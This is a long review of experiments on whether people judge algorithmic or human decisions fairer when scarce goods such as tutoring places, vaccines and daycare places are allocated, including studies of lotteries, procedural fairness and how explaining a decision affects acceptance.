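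The design made the effect of the outcome somewhat easier to detect than the effect of the explanation. Each participant both won and lost, so they could compare the two outcomes, but they saw only one level of explanation. The explanations described how the system worked but not why a particular participant had lost. Everyone stated their preferences beforehand, so the experiment cannot show what difference it makes to let people do so. Participants also knew that no real garden plot was at stake.

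People can also care about outcomes that do not affect them. Lünich and Kieslich (2022), in *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference on the legitimacy*, surveyed 1,602 people in Germany in spring 2021, before the general public could get a COVID-19 vaccine. Respondents rated how they would feel about early vaccination for various groups on a scale from 1 to 5. Teachers scored 4.31 and prisoners 2.09, although both faced a high risk of infection.

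Respondents then read that either teachers or prisoners would be vaccinated first, and that either an algorithm or Germany's standing vaccination commission had drawn up the plan. The researchers call their measure legitimacy, but they asked whether people accepted, agreed with, recognised and felt satisfied with the decision. These questions are closer to measuring acceptance of the decision than belief that the commission or the algorithm was entitled to make it.

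Acceptance was 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale when prisoners had priority (a standardised effect of −0.28). Lünich and Kieslich found no evidence that it mattered whether the algorithm or the commission had decided. Giving prisoners priority lowered acceptance as much among respondents who already trusted the decision-maker as among those who did not.

Still, acceptance fell much less than the respondents' preferences might suggest. They rated early vaccination for prisoners 2.2 points below early vaccination for teachers, but their acceptance of the two differed by only 0.66. Many people seem to have tolerated a priority they disliked. Respect for orderly decisions could explain this, but so could most respondents having little to lose personally. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because no respondent read about a plan drawn up carelessly or corruptly.

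Esaiasson et al. and Esch et al. both found that people judge a procedure partly by its result. In the experiment with the imaginary AI system, this was probably simple bias, since the researchers picked winners at random and one result revealed little about how the system worked. But outside the laboratory, a bad result can be good evidence of a bad procedure. Lünich and Kieslich describe a program that assigned vaccination appointments in Bavaria in early 2021, giving priority to older people. It treated younger people in the priority group, such as medical staff, as if they had a random age between 80 and 100, so they usually ranked ahead of people who had just turned 80. Few 80-year-olds got an appointment, and their complaints exposed the fault. Likewise, if the weakest readers all miss out on tutoring, their parents have good reason to ask how the school's program works.

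### Accepting a decision and trusting an institution

Supporters of procedural justice research can accept these results but argue that the experiments measured the wrong thing. In 1988, Lind and Tyler suggested that when people say how satisfied they are with a result, they are reacting to a single decision, but when they judge a leader or an institution, they take a longer view of their place in the group. A mother may never accept that her son missed out on tutoring, but a fair procedure might keep her from concluding that the school is run for other people's children.

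Folger and Konovsky (1989), in *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to Pay Raise Decisions*, found this pattern at an American factory. They asked 217 employees whether the amount of their latest pay rise was fair and how their supervisor had decided it, for example whether the supervisor had considered their views and whether they could appeal. The table shows the percentage of the variation in each of the employees' attitudes that each kind of fairness explained after accounting for the other. An asterisk again marks figures too small to distinguish from zero.

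| Attitude | Added by fairness of the procedure | Added by fairness of the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the pay rise | 8.6 | 18.7 |
| Commitment to the company | 10.9 | 2.2* |
| Trust in the supervisor | 25.0 | 0.5* |

Employees' views of the size of their pay rise were a good predictor of their satisfaction with pay but added almost nothing to the prediction of trust. Similarly, the percentage rise in the company's records had a correlation of 0.33 with satisfaction but only 0.15 with trust and 0.11 with commitment.

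This shows only that people who think a procedure was fair also tend to trust the person who ran it, not that the company could gain trust by changing the procedure. Employees who already trusted their supervisor may have rated the procedure favorably for that reason, a possibility Folger and Konovsky acknowledge. The two measures also overlap, because one of the questions about procedure was whether the supervisor had been honest and ethical, and employees who distrust their supervisor can hardly answer yes.

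An experiment avoids this difficulty by changing the procedure. For *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support* (2018), Magalhães and Abril recruited 939 voters in Portugal in 2017, mostly through social networks. They adapted the Swedish model to measure satisfaction with the city council. Respondents imagined that their mayor had to choose between restoring run-down historic buildings and making municipal buildings accessible to disabled people. The mayor always chose accessibility, so people who preferred restoration lost.

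Each of the three experiments randomly varied one feature of the process. In one, the mayor either let citizens speak at a public meeting or decided in a closed one. In another, the mayor consulted either independent experts or allies from the mayor's own party. In the third, the mayor published the documents either before the decision or only afterwards on request. In every experiment, the fairer process raised satisfaction about twice as much as the preferred outcome did. On a standardised scale, the effects of process and outcome were 0.42 and 0.20 for public meetings, 0.37 and 0.19 for experts, and 0.48 and 0.20 for documents.

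That reverses the Swedish result, perhaps because the Portuguese experiment measured approval of the authority rather than acceptance of the decision. But the Portuguese mayor's bad procedures were also plainly bad, while many of the Swedish comparisons were between respectable alternatives. Losing was also easier to bear in Portugal, because both projects would benefit the town and few people strongly oppose wheelchair ramps. An experiment that measured both acceptance of the decision and support for the authority, using the same procedures and outcomes, could show which difference mattered.

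Magalhães and Abril also tested whether fair procedures make people care less about the outcome. They found some evidence that the outcome mattered less to people who thought the process was fair in the experiment on documents, but not in the other two. This is more encouraging for losers than the Swedish and German results, though one effect out of three is weak evidence.

A favourable outcome may also fail to make up for an unfair procedure. Rasmussen and Reher (2022), in *Inequality in interest group involvement and the legitimacy*, ran survey experiments in Britain, the United States and Germany on how governments consult interest groups. Consultation raised the perceived legitimacy of the process less when some kinds of group took part more than others. A policy that matched the views of the under-represented groups did not make up for this imbalance. The study measured the perceived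 legitimacy of the process, which people can doubt while still accepting the policy.

None of these experiments tests what happens over time. The Portuguese respondents judged a mayor after one imaginary decision, and the factory employees answered a single questionnaire. *Procedural Fairness, the Economy, and Support for Political Authorities* (Magalhães and Conraria, 2018) comes closer by looking at support for governing parties. It reports that this support seems to depend less on the state of the economy where government is impartial. If so, an authority with a good record of impartiality might survive bad results that would ruin one with a poor record. But impartial governments differ from others in many ways besides their procedures, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment's.

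Esaiasson and colleagues also think that fair procedures may build trust in the long run, even if they do little for any single decision. The German vaccine survey gives some reason to doubt that this trust would make the school's next refusal easier to accept. People with more general trust in AI were much more likely to think that an algorithm was a good way to distribute vaccines (a standardised effect of 0.56). But when Lünich and Kieslich asked about a particular decision, trust in whoever had made it had almost no relation to whether people accepted it. Parents could likewise support the school's program and still object when their own child misses out.

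## Are algorithms or people judged fairer at handing out scarce goods?

Researchers have found majorities on both sides. *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (Johnson and Zhang, 2025) found that most American parents thought an algorithm would allocate tutoring places more fairly than any of four older methods. *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) surveyed nationally representative samples in six countries and found that strong majorities wanted a human to decide. The surveys compared the algorithm with different alternatives and asked different questions about them, which accounts for some of the conflict, but the rest is harder to explain.

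### What American parents thought

Johnson and Zhang's case is close to that of the school with 40 places. In November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, 4,378 American parents read about a school district that could afford tutors for only 15 per cent of the pupils who had fallen behind during the pandemic. The district was using one of four methods, which the researchers chose at random for each parent:

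- School counselors used their judgment and personal knowledge of the pupils.
- Parents asked for a tutor if they thought their child needed one and they could not afford to pay.
- Counselors applied a cut-off for test scores and family income.
- The district held a lottery, with better odds for pupils in academic and financial need.

An analytics team in the district had proposed an algorithm instead. It would learn from ten years of pupil records which factors predicted failure in ninth grade, and counselors would assign tutors to the current pupils it identified. All the methods used schoolwork and family finances, so that parents would compare the procedures rather than the criteria. Parents then said which of the two methods they had read about was fairer.

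Eighty-one per cent chose the algorithm over the lottery, and 61 per cent chose it over the cut-off. Its lead over people was narrow, with 54 to 56 per cent choosing it over counselors and parents' requests.

The parents were also less sure than the percentages suggest. On a scale from 1 (the older method is definitely fairer) to 5 (the algorithm is definitely fairer), with 3 meaning "not sure", the average was 3.57 against the lottery, 3.17 against the cut-off and about 3.1 against the two human methods. An average so close to the middle can mean that most parents had no firm view or that confident answers on both sides cancelled out.

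Each parent compared the algorithm with only one other method, so none chose between, say, counselors and a lottery. Counselors did much better than the lottery when each was compared with the algorithm, which suggests, but doesn't directly show, that parents would have preferred counselors.

### Who preferred the algorithm

The overall results were narrow, but groups of parents differed widely. Among parents with a college degree, 70 per cent thought the algorithm fairer than parents' requests, compared with 40 per cent of those with no more than a high school education. The political gap was just as large, with 62 per cent of liberals and 32 per cent of conservatives thinking the algorithm fairer. College graduates were also more favourable to the algorithm when the alternative was a counselor, but liberals and conservatives hardly differed on that comparison. Large majorities of every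 group preferred the algorithm to the lottery.

It was the less educated parents who thought a system based on parents' requests was fair. Johnson and Zhang had expected the opposite, because earlier research found that schools respond more readily to well-off parents, who know how to press their case. They also found few consistent differences by race or ethnicity, though they had expected some because Black and Hispanic parents often meet barriers when they deal with schools.

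If the earlier research is right, many parents favour a procedure that tends to put their own children at a disadvantage. They may not know this, or they may know it and still think a parent who asks for help deserves an answer. Johnson and Zhang did not measure which pupils each method would have reached, and they note that research comparing the actual fairness of such methods is limited.

Parents also explained their choices in their own words. The researchers coded 422 of the answers by hand and had a language model code the rest, after checking that it matched their own coding of a test sample 86 to 91 per cent of the time. Targeting was one of the two main themes, and almost everyone who mentioned it thought that tutors should go to the pupils who needed them most. The main complaint about the lottery was that it could give a tutor to a child who was doing fine. Concern about targeting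 also counted against the cut-off, because parents believed that the algorithm used more than one test score and the family's income.

The other theme was whether decisions should rely on personal knowledge of the child. Parents who chose the algorithm liked its distance from the families. They said that counselors might have favourites and that some children have no parent who will ask for help. Parents who chose counselors or requests thought this distance meant that the algorithm lacked knowledge of the child. One wrote, "The predictive model doesn't SEE what's going on. A person does." Others thought that a family that asked for help was more likely to make good use of a tutor.

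Of Leventhal's criteria, supporters of the algorithm were thinking mainly about bias suppression and its opponents about accuracy. But both sides wanted the tutors to reach the right pupils. They disagreed about whether school records or a person who knows the child is the better guide to need, which is partly a question of fact. A district could test it by comparing the pupils each method selects with those who later fail. Some of the disagreement would remain, because a parent who thinks asking for help should count for something is making a moral claim.

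### What happened when parents heard about a fault

Parents taking the survey then read that, a year after the district adopted the algorithm, staff noticed it was rating pupils whose families moved often as low need, because it had no grades or test scores from their old districts. Many of these pupils came from poorer families, and the algorithm never recommended them for a tutor. The researchers based this fault on real problems with incomplete school records.

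Before the news, 63 per cent of parents had thought the algorithm fairer than the method they compared it with. Afterwards, 43 per cent said the district should use it. Among those who had thought it fairer, 37 per cent now recommended against it. That share was about 44 per cent for parents with a high school education or less and 34 per cent for college graduates. Parents with incomes under $30,000 were also about 8 percentage points more likely to turn against it than those with incomes over $100,000. Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly, though the researchers had expected liberals to be more troubled by unequal treatment.

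Sociologists have long warned that algorithms can make unequal treatment look objective and so help people accept it. These results only partly support that warning. Parents did not simply defer to the computer, and their support for the algorithm fell by 20 percentage points after they read one paragraph. However, that paragraph called the problem "an alarming pattern" and was clearly marked as an update. Most parents would learn far less about a real system. Johnson and Zhang think the paragraph probably pushed every group towards a more negative view.

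Continued support also doesn't prove that parents were content with the bias. They heard about no faults in the older methods, and a parent might reasonably think that a lottery or an overworked counselor would miss even more of these children. She might also assume that the district would fix the missing records. The survey included no questions about either belief. Its main question also changed, from which method was fairer to which one the district should use, so the fall from 63 to 43 per cent doesn't only reflect changed opinions about fairness.

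Johnson and Zhang suggest that the difference between richer and poorer parents could also let a faulty system last longer than it should, if the people least exposed to an algorithm's mistakes are the least moved by them and have the most influence over schools. Their data show a difference in attitudes of 8 to 10 points, but don't show that those attitudes decide what districts do.

### Can people want a human they think is biased?

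Kaiser and colleagues asked about ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks. Some respondents learned nothing about either decision-maker, while others read a brief account of the human's expertise, the data behind the algorithm, or both. The researchers' finding fits a large body of research on algorithm aversion, a reluctance to let an algorithm decide even when it might decide well.

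But two of the same researchers, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), found in *In Praise of Computation* that people were about equally divided when given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in various settings. After learning something about the algorithm, many moved towards it, while many others kept their original choice. The even split in this survey and the strong majority for humans in another suggest that there is no single level of aversion to algorithms.

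People can prefer a human decision-maker even when they think an algorithm is more impartial, so perceived unfairness may not fully explain aversion to algorithms. Business-school researchers reported three online experiments on this in 2022. They asked about 120 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced manager would judge the application and one where an AI program would. On a scale from −10 (the manager is more impartial) to +10 (the program is more impartial), the average answer was +4.2, but 77 per cent wanted the manager to decide about them.

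They also thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job. One participant objected that a machine would ignore their charm. People like impartiality when others are being judged, but an applicant who expects to make a good impression has something to lose from it. A mother who gets on well with the head teacher could object to a program that selects pupils for tutoring for the same reason.

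In the second experiment, 369 people chose between an impartial program and a biased human to make decisions about hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans. When they knew the human was biased in their favour, 63 per cent chose the human, compared with 19 per cent when they knew the bias was against them. When they knew the human was biased but not in which direction, 63 per cent chose the program.

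These choices follow self-interest closely. Only one group did not know whom the bias would help, and most of that group wanted impartiality. The descriptions also made the choice unusually easy by stating as fact that the program had no demographic preferences. Few applicants could be certain of that outside an experiment, and the pupils whose families often moved would have been wrong to assume it.

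The researchers concluded that people's preference for humans reverses once human bias comes to mind, but their third experiment supports a weaker claim. They asked 318 people to imagine working in a shop and applying for a better job, either as someone highly respected in the trade or as someone others looked down on. Participants then chose whether an AI or a human manager would interview them. Among the respected, 19 per cent chose the AI, compared with 41 per cent of those looked down on. Most people who had reason to fear unfair treatment therefore still chose the human. The preference reversed only when the researchers told people outright that the human was biased.

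### Why lotteries do badly

Scholars have recommended lotteries for research grants, school places and medical treatment partly because a lottery is as impartial as any procedure can be. If people mainly wanted impartiality, they should like lotteries at least as much as algorithms.

Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2026), in *Lottery or Triage?*, surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries between November 2020 and May 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce or not yet available. Half read that a lottery would decide which nurses got the vaccine, and half that a committee of expert physicians would set the priorities. Respondents rated how appropriate their assigned method was from 0 to 100. The lottery averaged 37, and the committee scored higher in every country.

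Approval of the lottery varied widely between countries, from 21% in Chile to 62% in India, though even in India more people approved of the committee. Nurses differ in age and health, so a committee could claim to find the ones at greatest risk. The experiment did not include an algorithm, and it did not test what people would think if all the nurses were equally vulnerable.

Some economists offered people a high reward that would be given out either by lottery or by a set of criteria, with the same odds of winning under both. People still preferred the criteria. They seemed to dislike the open use of a lottery, and they found it more acceptable when they could first make a decision of their own, even though it had no effect on what they won. Overconfidence about how well they would do on the criteria did not explain their preference.

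People appear to have two objections to lotteries. The practical one, which the American parents raised, is that a draw wastes scarce goods on people who need them less. The other is that a draw leaves the result to luck at all. Johnson and Zhang think this may conflict with a belief in merit, which is strong in the United States. An algorithm seems to avoid both objections because there is a reason for each of its choices. For this comparison, having a reason matters more than whether the reason is good. A head teacher who chose between equally needy pupils with a meaningless score might therefore meet less resistance than one who drew names from a hat, although the lottery would be more honest and nobody has tested that exact case.

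### What people choose when money is at stake

In all the studies so far except perhaps the economists', respondents judged decisions that would not affect them. In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022), the decision affected how much money participants themselves received. In this online experiment, pairs of participants earned tokens in three tasks, which rewarded different things, such as effort and talent. Participants chose whether a third person or an algorithm would redistribute the tokens between the two of them, and later rated how fair the decision was and how satisfied they were with it.

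Chugunova and Luhan chose this problem because it has no correct answer. A player who worked hard may think earnings should follow effort, while another may want an equal split. Earlier research had found people especially unwilling to leave such moral questions to a machine, so the researchers expected most participants to choose the human, at least when the human had no opportunity to be biased.

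More than 63 per cent chose the algorithm. To create the possibility of bias, the researchers had grouped participants by which painting they preferred, and in some versions of the experiment the human could see who belonged to which group. Participants were just as likely to choose the algorithm when the human could not see the groups, so fear of discrimination does not explain their choice. Those who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were less likely to choose the algorithm, possibly because they hoped a human would see that they deserved it.

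The algorithm lost its advantage once participants saw the decisions. They thought its decisions about as fair as the human ones but were slightly less satisfied with them, whatever they received. Losing tokens sharply lowered ratings of both fairness and satisfaction. Participants reacted most strongly against splits that seemed to follow no principle of fairness. They tolerated a split that departed from their own ideal if another recognisable ideal, such as equality or reward for effort, could justify it.

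This counted against the algorithm, because it was a simple one and its decisions were less likely than the human ones to fit a single principle. Chugunova and Luhan think this partly explains the lower satisfaction. If so, participants were reacting to a badly designed program rather than to automation itself. The result is also the opposite of what the parents feared about counselors, since the humans here were more consistent than the algorithm, even though consistency is supposed to be the machine's great strength.

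Chugunova and Luhan describe a field experiment by Bai and colleagues, reported in 2020, in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba. Workers there collect goods from the shelves according to lists, some of which are presumably harder than others. One group received its lists from a computer terminal and another from a human manager. The terminal group thought the distribution fairer and picked goods almost 20 per cent more efficiently.

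This is stronger evidence than ratings of an imaginary case, because the workers actually used the lists and the researchers measured their behavior. But they may have worked faster partly because getting a list from a screen is quicker or less irritating than getting it from a boss. The workers also weren't competing for something they badly needed. A worker who gets a hard list today may get an easy one tomorrow, but a child who misses out on tutoring may not get another chance.

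Another workplace study in the same review suggests that people's behaviour doesn't always reflect how fair they think a decision is. Employees worked less hard when an automatic system set the performance threshold for a bonus than when a person set it case by case, apparently because they expected the automatic threshold to be lower and thought they could earn the bonus with less effort.

People who depend on welfare may view algorithms differently from warehouse workers. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, researchers asked people in Britain, including benefit claimants, about using AI to decide on Universal Credit, the country's main welfare payment. Many said they would prefer human case workers even if the AI were just as fast and accurate. This question is a stricter test than those in most surveys because it removes the usual practical objection to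 algorithms. The answers suggest that these people value something about case workers besides correct decisions, though some may not have believed that the AI would be equally accurate.

### Why do the studies disagree?

The table compares the studies by what participants were offered and what they were asked. Where only a publication date is available, the fieldwork took place in that year or earlier.

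| Study | Fieldwork | What was at stake | Alternative to the algorithm | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Zhang | November 2021 | Tutoring, imaginary | Lottery, cut-off, counselors or parents' requests | Which is fairer | 54 to 81 per cent chose the algorithm |
| Kaiser and colleagues | Published February 2025 | Ten decisions, mostly about serious risks | A human | Which they prefer | Strong majorities for the human |
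| Sunstein and Reisch | Accepted January 2025 | Various decisions | A human | Which they prefer | About evenly divided |
| Job application experiment | Published 2022 | A job, imaginary | A manager | Which is more impartial, and which they prefer | AI more impartial, but 77 per cent chose the manager |
| Chugunova and Luhan | Published March 2022 | Tokens they had earned | A human | Which they choose, then how they rate the decision | Over 63 per cent chose the algorithm; equally fair, less satisfying |
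| Alibaba warehouse | Published 2020 | Real work | A manager | How fair the lists are | Lists from the terminal fairer |
| Thomas and colleagues | November 2020 to May 2021 | Vaccines for nurses, imaginary | No algorithm: lottery or expert committee | How appropriate it is | Committee ahead in all 14 countries |

The alternative to the algorithm clearly matters. Johnson and Zhang assigned it at random, so the difference of more than 25 points between the lottery and the human methods must come from the alternative and not from the kind of parent who answered. A survey will make algorithms look popular if it compares them only with lotteries, but not if it compares them only with trusted experts. The choice of alternative cannot explain the whole conflict, though, because a small majority of American parents and a larger majority of Chugunova and Luhan's participants preferred the algorithm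 even to people.

The wording of the question probably explains more of the difference. In the job application experiment, the same people rated the AI as more impartial but chose the manager. If parents think the same way, many could call the algorithm fairer and still want a counselor to decide about their own child. The results would then be compatible, since Johnson and Zhang asked about fairness and Kaiser and colleagues asked about preference. This is an inference, because no study in the table randomly assigned people to one question or the other. Johnson and Zhang did ask what the district should do, but only after telling parents about the fault.

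Before judging the algorithm, parents also read what data it used and what it predicted, and they had to explain it in their own words. Sunstein and Reisch found that such information makes many people more favorable to algorithms, so people may be more resistant in a survey that mentions only "an algorithm". The effect has limits, since people who read Chen and colleagues' court stories doubted the algorithm's accuracy despite the assurances in the text. In the tutoring case, counselors also remained responsible for providing the tutors, which may have reassured parents that the school was not leaving everything to a machine.

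Whether the kind of good matters is less clear. Esch and colleagues found more acceptance of algorithms where people saw a task as mechanical, which fits the view that people accept algorithms for analytical tasks and reject them for tasks that call for human understanding. But in the division of earnings between two people with different ideas of fairness, most participants chose the algorithm, although that view would assign the task to a human. The kind of case also made little difference to the gap between human and algorithm in the court stories, and Lünich and Kieslich found no evidence of a gap for vaccines.

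Tutoring may still be a special case, because it helps pupils catch up. Johnson and Zhang wonder whether liberal, college-educated parents would be as keen on an algorithm that awarded places at a selective school, since they could then lose places they now know how to get for their children.

Critics of algorithms often mention opacity first, meaning the difficulty of seeing how a decision was made, though people cannot see how a counselor reasons either. None of the studies in the table varied opacity, so they cannot show how much it affects perceived fairness. The parents read a plain summary of the algorithm, but Chugunova and Luhan's participants chose between two decision-makers whose reasoning they could not inspect, and still preferred the algorithm.

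Having something at stake does not consistently make people prefer algorithms or humans. Warehouse workers and people playing for money leaned towards the algorithm, while many people asked about British welfare wanted a human. Preferences may depend more on which decision-maker people expect to treat them better. The high earners in the redistribution experiment were less inclined to choose the algorithm, job applicants liked a biased manager who was on their side, and the parents closest to the algorithm's mistakes were the most likely to turn against it. This fits the finding from other experiments that outcomes matter more to people than procedures, but it cannot explain everything, since less educated parents favoured a system of requests that usually serves them badly.

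The effect of time is the hardest to separate from other influences. The parents answered in 2021, and Chugunova and Luhan had finished their experiment by March 2022, so neither group had used the conversational AI systems that hundreds of millions of people have since tried. Parents who now use chatbots might answer Johnson and Zhang's questions quite differently. The surveys published in early 2025 do not show a clear shift in either direction, since respondents were evenly split in one and strongly preferred humans in the other. These surveys also covered different decisions from the earlier studies, so even a large difference in results would not have shown that opinions had changed. Only repeating the same questions could show that.

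## Does it help to disclose the rule or explain the decision?

People usually rate a decision as fairer when they read why a particular applicant was turned down, especially if a machine made the decision. Publishing the general rule helps less, and can do harm if people dislike the rule or cannot see how it led to the result. Even a phrase that explains nothing raises ratings a little, so a high rating does not prove that people learned anything from the explanation.

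### Four things called transparency

People who call an algorithm opaque usually ask for transparency, by which they may mean any of four things. Suppose a city has too few daycare places and turns down a mother's application for her three-year-old daughter. The table shows what the city could write to her.

| What the city discloses | Sentence in the letter |
|---|---|
| That it uses an algorithm | "A computer program made this decision, and no member of staff reviewed it." |
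| The rule (rule disclosure) | "Brothers and sisters of children at the centre come first. We then give places to the families who live nearest." |
| The reasons for her result (case explanation) | "Your daughter has no brother or sister at the centre. The last place went to a family 600 metres away, and you live 900 metres away." |
| Why the rule is right (justification) | "We put siblings first so that parents don't have to travel to two centres, and neighbours next so that small children can walk." |

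The mother can use each sentence for something different. If she knows that a program decided, she can ask for a person to look at her case. If she had known the rule in advance, she could have guessed her chances and applied to a nearer centre. The case explanation gives her a fact to check. If she actually lives 500 metres away, the city has made a mistake. She can dispute the justification, which contains no fact about her, by arguing that working parents should come before neighbours.

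European law draws part of this distinction. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) separates general explanations of how a system works, which an operator can give in advance, from specific explanations of how it reached one result. The EU's AI Act includes a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the main purpose of a similar right in data protection law is to let people contest automated decisions. Several legal scholars think specific explanations serve this purpose better. In the daycare letter example, the mother cannot dispute a distance she has never seen.

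However, most of the experiments measure whether an explanation improves people's opinion of a decision, and they rarely test whether it helps anyone contest one.

### Which reasons make a refusal seem fairer?

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) compared several kinds of reasons for human and automated decisions. Its 4,250 participants matched the German population aged 18 to 69 in age, gender and education. Each participant read three stories, in which the authorities turned down an Afghan asylum seeker who asked to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother who applied for a bilingual daycare place within walking distance of her home, and a graduate who applied for a master's programme in psychology.

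The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five kinds of refusal letter. In the daycare story, the mother received one of the following:

- no reasons
- an empty formula, that the city allocates places under the applicable regulations
- the rule, that places depend on the capacity of the centres she chose
- the rule and the cause, that those centres had no free place
- the rule and a counterfactual, which is a change that would have led to a different result: she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away

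Some of the letters ended with the signature of an official named Meyer, and others contained a note that the decision was fully automatic. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

The table shows how many points each letter added compared with a letter without reasons, and how much higher human decisions still scored than automated ones. The researchers estimated these differences in separate models, so the figures don't match exactly.

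| Letter | Gain for human decisions | Gain for automated decisions | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | – | – | 0.58 |
| Empty formula | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Rule and counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| Rule and cause | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.19 |

Every kind of reason helped, and reasons about the applicant's own case helped most. The letters that gave those reasons also stated the rule, so I subtract the effect of the rule-only letter to find what the case explanation added. Explaining the cause added 0.74 points when a machine decided (1.22 − 0.48) and 0.48 points when a human did (0.82 − 0.34). Causes and counterfactuals helped about equally overall, though the cause helped more in the daycare story. Participants may have felt that the counterfactual blamed the mother for choosing centres near her home.

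The lead of human over automated decisions fell by about two-thirds when the letter gave specific reasons. In the refugee and university stories, the remaining lead was indistinguishable from zero, but in the daycare story humans stayed ahead by 0.26 to 0.36 points. An automated refusal that gave the cause scored about a quarter of a point higher than a human refusal with the empty formula. Chen and colleagues found that hearings could similarly offset the disadvantage of automation. Henning and Langenbach note that German law exempts authorities from giving reasons for some automated decisions, although reasons raised the ratings of automated decisions most.

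The letters without reasons come closest to testing the effect of disclosing only that an algorithm is used. Ratings were 0.58 points lower when participants read that a machine had decided than when they read a letter signed by an official. This comparison cannot show what an operator would gain or lose by not disclosing that it uses an algorithm.

Specific reasons may also have changed what participants thought of the result. Their ratings of the decision and of the applicant's treatment were highly correlated (0.88). Someone who learns that the nearby centres are full may conclude that the city had no place to give, which is a judgment about the outcome as much as the procedure.

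Even the best letters brought average ratings only to about the middle of the scale. Participants were also judging somebody else's refusal, and the researchers did not ask whether they would accept it. Esch and colleagues did ask about acceptance and found no benefit from explanations, but their explanations were general. The two experiments are compatible if explanations of the specific case help and general ones do little.

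### When disclosure backfires

Explaining a decision in detail can make disappointed people angrier by showing them how they lost. Students at one university complained to their instructor that some teaching assistants had marked more harshly than others. The students calmed down when he promised to adjust the grades statistically, but they got upset again when they saw the original and adjusted grades.

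That episode inspired an experiment in an online course, which Kizilcec published in 2016 as *How Much Information?*. He studied 103 learners whose essays other learners had graded. One group saw only their final grades. A second group also read that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grades for the graders' bias and accuracy. A third group read the same explanation and also saw each grader's original mark and how the procedure had changed it.

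The learners then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted the other learners to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged their answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted a grade as disappointing if it was more than two points below the grade the learner had given herself.

| What learners saw | Trust after a disappointing grade | Trust after other grades |
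|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and original marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Learners who read only about the procedure trusted the system about equally whether or not their grade had disappointed them. Among learners who also saw the original marks, those disappointed by their grade again trusted it much less. Kizilcec offers two explanations. The extra figures may have confused people, who said they understood the grading less well than those who read only about the procedure. Or the figures may have drawn their attention back to the bad result. A learner could now see that the program had reduced a generous mark.

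He concludes that designers should provide some transparency but not too much. The evidence for this is weak, since the six groups in the table averaged only 17 people each. The gap also closed partly because satisfied learners trusted the system less when they read about the procedure (3.70 instead of 4.18), which is hardly an improvement. And because the score included learners' own sense of understanding, an explanation could raise the score without making them think the grade was fairer.

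Later experiments do not show a general penalty for detail. In the German experiment, the letters with the most information did best on average, and Esch and colleagues' longest explanation did no worse than their shortest. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, used stories about a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud to test access to a government algorithm separately from an explanation of its decision. He found that the explanation raised trust. When Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the experiment in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, explanations raised trust again, but access also mattered, which it had not in the original. FORRT's atlas of replications therefore classes the outcome as mixed.

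Disclosing a rule can also help less when readers cannot see how it produced the result. In the German university story, publishing the rule raised ratings by only 0.17 points, compared with 0.51 for the empty formula. The letter gave an admission limit of 2.10, and the graduate had a grade of 1.90, which is better in the German system, so she appeared to have qualified. The letter also mentioned that applicants needed a relevant degree, but only the letters with specific reasons explained that she had 8 credits in biological psychology instead of the required 10. Henning and Langenbach suggest that this rule may have done badly because it was much longer than the others. They did not vary the rule's length separately, so either explanation could be right.

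People may also understand a rule and still reject it. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) compared people's trust in algorithms that were described differently. "Affirmative" usually means favouring a disadvantaged group. People trusted an affirmative algorithm 0.59 points less than a control group trusted its algorithm, and a discriminatory one 0.92 points less. The difference between those two drops was not statistically reliable. A city that gives priority to children from poor families could therefore lose trust by saying so. That is a poor reason to hide the rule, because residents who object have learned how their city actually distributes places.

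An operator could try to win these people over by justifying the rule. Kizilcec thinks his account of the grading procedure may have worked partly because it presented the adjustment as a fair way to reduce bias. But people may not believe an operator that praises its own program. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes an experiment in which Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler surveyed nearly 250 people who had applied for a role in an online exercise and been accepted or rejected. The applicants did not believe assurances that the AI was unbiased, and the assurances could even make them resentful.

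Applicants have to take on trust an assurance that a program is unbiased, but they can judge for themselves a reason for a particular rule, such as sparing parents a trip to two daycare centres. The published rule in the German daycare story included a reason of this kind, that the city wanted children to have care close to home. Publishing the rule raised ratings by 0.69 points in that story, more than in the other two. This is only a hint that justification helps, because the three stories differed in many other ways.

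### Reasons that explain nothing

In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues showed that a reason may need little content for people to accept it. A researcher approached people at a library copier and asked to go first. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) report in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* that when the request was for five pages, 60 per cent agreed without hearing a reason, 94 per cent agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies".

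Researchers call such a reason placebic because it seems to work like a placebo. Its effect depends on people not paying much attention. According to *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021), placebic reasons stopped working in Langer's experiment when the request was larger, but informative ones still had an effect.

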